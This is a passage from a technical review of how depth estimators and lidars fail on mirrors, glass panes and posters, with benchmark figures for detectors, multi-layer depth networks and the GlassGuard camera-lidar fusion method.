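For a robot with a stereo camera, ordinary matching is simpler and already handles such pictures well at close range. Software can also match two views from a single moving camera if the camera's movement is known. Karim and colleagues compare their procedure with detectors and failure predictors, but not with ordinary matching, so the benefit of testing explanations on posters is uncertain. The case for testing explanations is stronger on mirrors, because matching places them at the wrong depth without warning.

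### What to do after an abstention

When Intervene3D abstains, Karim and colleagues use the network's depth to compute their scores. A robot that did the same could correctly abstain on a poster and still drive into it. A safer policy is to assume the nearest of the possible surfaces is there, slow down, and try a longer movement or another sensor. The drawback is that the robot would treat a real doorway as an obstacle whenever it couldn't rule out a pane of glass or a mirror.

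A system can also decline to answer without moving the camera. Karim and colleagues trained a small add-on network to predict from Depth Anything V2's internal features whether a photograph would fool the model. Keeping only the 70% of photographs with the highest confidence scores from the add-on reduced the share that fooled the model from 35.0% to 18.7%. Predictors of this kind may partly learn which categories are difficult. On networks and scenes it had not trained on, a related classifier that used measurements such as texture and region size ranked a photograph that fooled the network above one that did not 86% of the time across all categories, but only about 70% of the time within the sheets or the posters alone.

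### Detectors of screens, mirrors and glass

A detector that marks every screen, mirror and pane would remove the need for hand-drawn regions. One released detector, HetNet, marked 96.7% of the mirrors in Karim and colleagues' 123 hand-marked photographs, but only 40.7% with weights from a different training set.

*3DRef* (Zhao and Schwertfeger, 2024) measured how well glass and mirror detectors transfer to new buildings. Scores are the average overlap between the detected and true regions, with 100% being a perfect match. EBLNet, a glass detector, fell from 88.7% on its original test set to 60.5% on the *3DRef* indoor recordings, and SATNet, a mirror detector, fell from 78.4% to 49.5%. After retraining on the new recordings, their scores rose to 86.7% and 82.5%. The recordings cover only three environments, so some of this recovery may come from familiarity with those places.

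Even a perfect outline shows only where a surface is in the image, not how far away it is. The usual remedy is to fit a plane to the surroundings. Karim and colleagues tested this with five detector set-ups, and it made the estimated surface less accurate in 52% to 54% of stereo cases. The figure for Intervene3D, which left most estimates unchanged, was 0.8%. Yet the median errors were almost identical, at 2.84% for one of the detectors and 2.89% for Intervene3D. Much of the accuracy lost with the detectors must therefore have been lost where the network's error was already small.

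### Returning more than one depth

An estimator that returns one depth per pixel can give the depth of a window or of the street behind it, but not both. *Marigold V2* (2026) shows how much the result depends on the training labels. The base model tended to predict nearer depths at glass because its training set labels the glass surface. Fine-tuning on the geometry behind the glass reduced the AbsRel for that geometry from 13.7% to 8.2%. The fine-tuned version would be useful for reconstructing the street but dangerous for a robot approaching the window.

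A multi-layer depth estimator returns a list of distances for each pixel, so it doesn't have to choose one. Wen, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing and Seeing Through the Glass*, define a new layer wherever the line of sight passes from one material to another, such as from air to glass. They collected 1,500 photographs of transparent objects and marked which points were nearer. When they tested ordinary estimators on the front surfaces alone, Depth Anything V2 put 85.3% of point pairs and 70.4% of groups of four points in the right order.

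The best multi-layer results come from *SeeGroup* (Wen and Deng, 2026), which lets the network predict the surfaces in any order. This raised accuracy on groups of four points across all layers from 61.3% to 70.1%. These scores measure depth order, so a network can correctly place a pane of glass in front of a street and still be wrong about the pane's distance.

Multi-layer depth does not solve posters. A poster of a corridor has one visible surface, and a network can still return a single layer at the corridor's depth. Multi-layer depth also helps little with mirrors, because Wen and colleagues turned off reflections when computing the training depths, so a reflected room never appears as a layer in their synthetic data. The benefit for a robot is with windows and glass doors, where it can use the first layer to avoid collisions and the others to recognise what lies beyond.

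### Lidar

Lidar measures a painted wall correctly, as in the road test, but it can fail on mirrors and glass. Suppose a pulse bounces off a mirror 2 m away and hits a cabinet another 3 m on. It returns after about 33 billionths of a second, instead of the 13 it would take if it came straight back from the mirror, so the sensor reports a phantom surface 5 m away, behind the mirror.

Zhao and Schwertfeger recorded three indoor environments with three lidars and counted the phantom points.

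| Environment | Ouster | Hesai | Livox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with mirrors | 9.3% | 10.8% | 29.2% |
| Office rooms | 2.4% | 3.8% | 11.6% |
| Office floor | 1.7% | 3.4% | 14.3% |

The sensors have different fields of view, so the table doesn't rank them fairly, but all three produced phantom points everywhere. Some lidars record several returns from one pulse, but discarding all except the first would leave most of the phantom points, because 77% of them were first returns. Zhao and Schwertfeger also found that screens and whiteboards can cause noise and holes, although less than mirrors and glass do. A glossy poster or monitor may therefore need its own lidar check.

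Glass can also leave sparse, fragmented or missing points in high-precision laser scans, as *GRAR* (2026) describes. Better sensors don't necessarily solve this. *Ghost-FWL* (Ikeda, Hara and colleagues, 2026) explains that greater sensitivity extends a lidar's range but also makes it pick up more of the weak, indirect reflections that create phantoms. The team instead made a full record of the returning light's strength over time and trained a network to recognise phantoms from it. Removing the phantoms cut false object detections by a factor of up to 50, but few commercial lidars provide this recording.

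### Combining a detector, lidar and later views

A camera can recognise glass that lidar misses, and lidar can measure the solid structures around it. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses both. A detector outlines the glass in the image, and the software builds candidate planes from lidar points on the frame and nearby structures, rejecting any whose direction conflicts with the outline. As the robot moves, the software projects each accepted plane into the new view and removes those that drift too far from the detected glass.

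They tested GlassGuard over 2.1 km of driving in nine scenes, and scored both missed glass and false obstacles in a map made of 1 m cubes. With an ordinary camera, GlassGuard found 82.1% of the glass at some point, compared with 61.0% for MonoGlass3D, a network that predicts glass planes from one image. GlassGuard also produced fewer false cubes per frame, 16.7 compared with 290.2. MonoGlass3D did better on glass within 2 m of the robot, covering 98.1% compared with GlassGuard's 84.4%, but it also blocked far more free space.

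Checking planes from later viewpoints also has a drawback, because it sometimes removes real panes. In four scenes, the check reduced the total number of false cubes by 10%, but it lowered coverage of glass within 2 m from 97.1% to 91.7%. Most of the resulting gaps closed within a few frames. Guo and colleagues still consider the check necessary for planes at the wrong distance that don't touch the floor, because no other part of their system can remove them.
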